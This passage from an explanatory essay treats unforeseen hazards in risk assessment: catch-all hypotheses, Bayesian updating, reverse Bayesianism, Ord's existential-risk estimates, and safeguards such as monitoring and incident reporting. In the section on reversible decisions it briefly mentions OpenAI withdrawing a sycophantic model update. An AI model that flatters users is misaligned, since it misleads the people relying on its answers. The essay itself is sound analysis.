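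If everyone had read last year's register first, perhaps only three hazards would appear once, and the estimate would drop to 5%. That figure could be correct, because the next person to read the register and write a list would probably add very little, but it describes only the staff and their register. The method would likewise have given a low chance of another new risk if applied to the last of the language models' Futures Wheel sessions, although specialists went on to find more.

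Both methods measure what assessors can think of, and neither can estimate how serious the missing hazards are. An organiser can tie the estimate more closely to actual events by applying the Good-Turing formula to recorded accidents instead of opinions. If a restaurant chain has recorded 200 accidents and six of them are each the only one of their kind, the next accident has about a 3% chance of being of a new kind. This works only while kitchens stay much the same, and only for accidents common enough to build up a large record, which rules out events such as reactor meltdowns.

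### A probability for "something else"

An assessor who has no way to count the missing hazards might still assign a probability to "something else." Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this makes sense.

The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the term "catch-all hypothesis" in 1970. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that, in his view, people reason about the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed, and the catch-all stands for all the others. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, it moves from the catch-all to the proposed hypotheses.

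Statisticians had already discussed the idea at a forum published in 1962, and Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces part of the exchange. One speaker thought a "something else" hypothesis was workable if one could honestly consider it rather improbable. In another excerpt, reproduced in Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2017), Dennis Lindley proposes giving the other hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. George Barnard objects that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that choosing the letter has "an emotional significance".

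Unlisted hazards also make it difficult to update on evidence. Suppose the restaurant's staff get headaches. The manager gives heat and dehydration a prior probability of 90% and "something else" 10%. If heat and dehydration were the cause, she would expect headaches this bad 5% of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, she also needs to know how often "something else" would produce such headaches, and she can't know that without saying what it is.

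| Chance of these headaches if the cause is "something else" | Updated probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 53% |

In the last row, for example, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53. Given the same headaches, an unknown cause can be almost negligible or more likely than not, depending on a number she has to invent.

An assessor might hope to identify a hazard's cause by ruling out the listed causes one by one until a single cause remains. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that this is unjustified if there is reason to think that there are plausible alternatives nobody has conceived. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists usually do have such a reason, because in the past they repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they held, and that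 later scientists accepted. Stanford's argument generalizes from history, so it gives little guidance on any particular hazard, such as whether a new refrigerant will damage the ozone layer, since not all new refrigerants have done so.

Criminal courts also have to decide how much weight to give to possibilities that nobody has thought of, because a defence lawyer can always say that there might be another explanation. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that judges and jurors should not consider guilt proven if they have good reasons, beyond the bare possibility, to believe that plausible, unconceived scenarios exist. A risk assessor could use the same standard and worry about unconceived hazards only when there are specific grounds, such as a new technology, a short record or a search by people with the same background.

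### When awareness grows

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) presents an economic theory of how a rational person might revise her probabilities when she learns of a possibility she had never considered. In this theory, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. Suppose the manager thinks her next closure will be due to a fire (60%) or a flood (40%), then learns that carbon monoxide could also cause one and gives it 10%. Fire falls to 54% and flood to 36%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

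Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this. If she learns about the gas from an engineer who mentions that a blocked flue can also start a fire, she should consider fire more likely relative to flood than she did before. She should keep the old ratio only if what she has become aware of is irrelevant to the comparison. A risk team therefore cannot assume that the other ratings in a register should stay the same when it adds a new entry.

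People can also expect to learn of new possibilities without knowing what they will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to cover this by assigning probabilities to the discovery of unknown consequences and a value to consequences that nobody can yet describe and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a belief about everything she has not thought of. They defend a more modest "subjective" catch-all, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects she has left out and may later be able to specify.

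Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to combat climate change, and even people who study it admit they don't know most of the possible side effects. A policymaker could prefer going ahead under every outcome she can think of and still reasonably refuse because there may be others she hasn't thought of.

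Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead is worth 10 points more than holding back under every named outcome, and 300 points less if something unforeseen happens. If the unforeseen has a 5% chance, the expected value of going ahead relative to holding back is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5.5, and she should hold back. If it has a 2% chance, the expected value is +3.8, and she should go ahead. The threshold is about 3%, and she can't find out by experiment whether the chance is above or below it. The theory shows that her caution can be consistent, and her choice reveals something about how much she fears the unknown, but the theory doesn't determine how much she should fear it.

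### Unforeseen risks to humanity

People who study the possible destruction of humanity include such catch-alls in their lists. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "something unforeseen" among the ways it could happen, arguing that it would be foolish to assume we have already imagined every significant risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, counting both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from unforeseen risks created by human activity at about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and more than 30 times his estimate for nuclear war.

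Ord did not neglect the hazards missing from his list, since his figure for them makes up nearly a fifth of the total. One reasonable argument for a high number is that a person making the same list in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and technology is still changing. But most dangerous inventions have not threatened everyone, and there is no historical case of an unforeseen hazard causing human extinction. Ord describes his estimates as rough and says they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. For unforeseen hazards, that gives a range of about 1% to 10%, and it is hard to say what evidence would favor one end over the other.

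Someone who accepts the estimate of 1 in 30 has a reason to spend money on general resilience, such as food stores or shelters, as well as on each named threat. But she can't use the estimate to choose between a food store and a shelter, because the better choice depends on what the unforeseen event turns out to be.

### Protection that does not need a description

Some safeguards work against hazards that nobody has described. Cooks kept meat cold and boiled their broth long before anyone had heard of salmonella. Four kinds are especially common in risk management: monitoring, safety margins, reversible decisions and incident reporting.

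Monitoring means measuring the state of a system regularly and investigating changes. The British team had been measuring Antarctic ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. But people still have to choose what to measure and believe the results. A NASA satellite recorded the same low ozone values, but its data-processing software flagged them as probable errors because they fell outside the range its programmers thought plausible. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. Slovic and colleagues note that people had long counted mining accidents among the harms of burning coal, while scientists were slow to detect the damage acid rain was doing to lakes and forests.

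Safety margins are extra strength or capacity beyond what the expected hazards require. The small pump at Browns Ferry provided such a margin, because it helped keep the reactor safe for hours although its designers had not intended it for emergency cooling. Well-trained staff with time to improvise also provide a margin. Lewis and colleagues thought that the Reactor Safety Study probably underrated operators' ability to rescue a situation, because fault trees cannot represent ingenuity.

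Margins cost money every year, even when nothing happens, and a hazard may exceed them. Tsunamis were among the eight common causes on the 1978 list, and the Fukushima plant in Japan had defences against them, but the 2011 wave was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Margins can also encourage people to take more risk. Slovic and colleagues cite evidence that dams and levees led people to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer but so much more destructive that the average yearly damage rose.

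Reversible decisions limit how much harm an unforeseen hazard can do. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, but the gases last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. An assessor who knew nothing about ozone could have asked in 1928 how anyone would get the gas back if it proved harmful. Nobody could have, which might have justified releasing less of it until scientists knew where it went. But caution would also have led to deaths, because the older refrigerants were killing people. A rule against everything irreversible would have blocked many products that turned out to be safe.

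Incident reporting collects near misses so that a mistake in one place can serve as a warning in others. Nobody has to predict a hazard for it to appear in these reports, because they describe events that have already happened. But the important reports are hard to find. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 study in which analysts for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission screened 19,400 reports from American nuclear plants between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail, identified 169 as possible forerunners of a serious accident, and judged 52 of those significant, or about one in 370 of the reports screened. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second.

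The analysts did this work after the meltdown, when they knew what a stuck valve could lead to. Before the meltdown, the Davis-Besse report was one of thousands about faults that had caused no accident. A reporting system therefore depends on readers who have the time to follow up unusual reports and the authority to make another plant change its procedures. Staff also stop reporting if they expect punishment. For some hazards, such as an engineered pandemic, there may be no smaller incident to report before the disaster.

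All four safeguards compete for money with protection against known hazards. The kitchen manager can justify the price of a fire blanket by pointing to the fryer. It is harder for her to justify a spare exit, a better extractor fan or an hour a week spent reading accident reports when she can't describe the hazard they would protect against. She can make the case more easily if the measure also helps with hazards she knows about. Good ventilation, for example, removes carbon monoxide and smoke as well as the fumes from a pan coating that nobody has tested.
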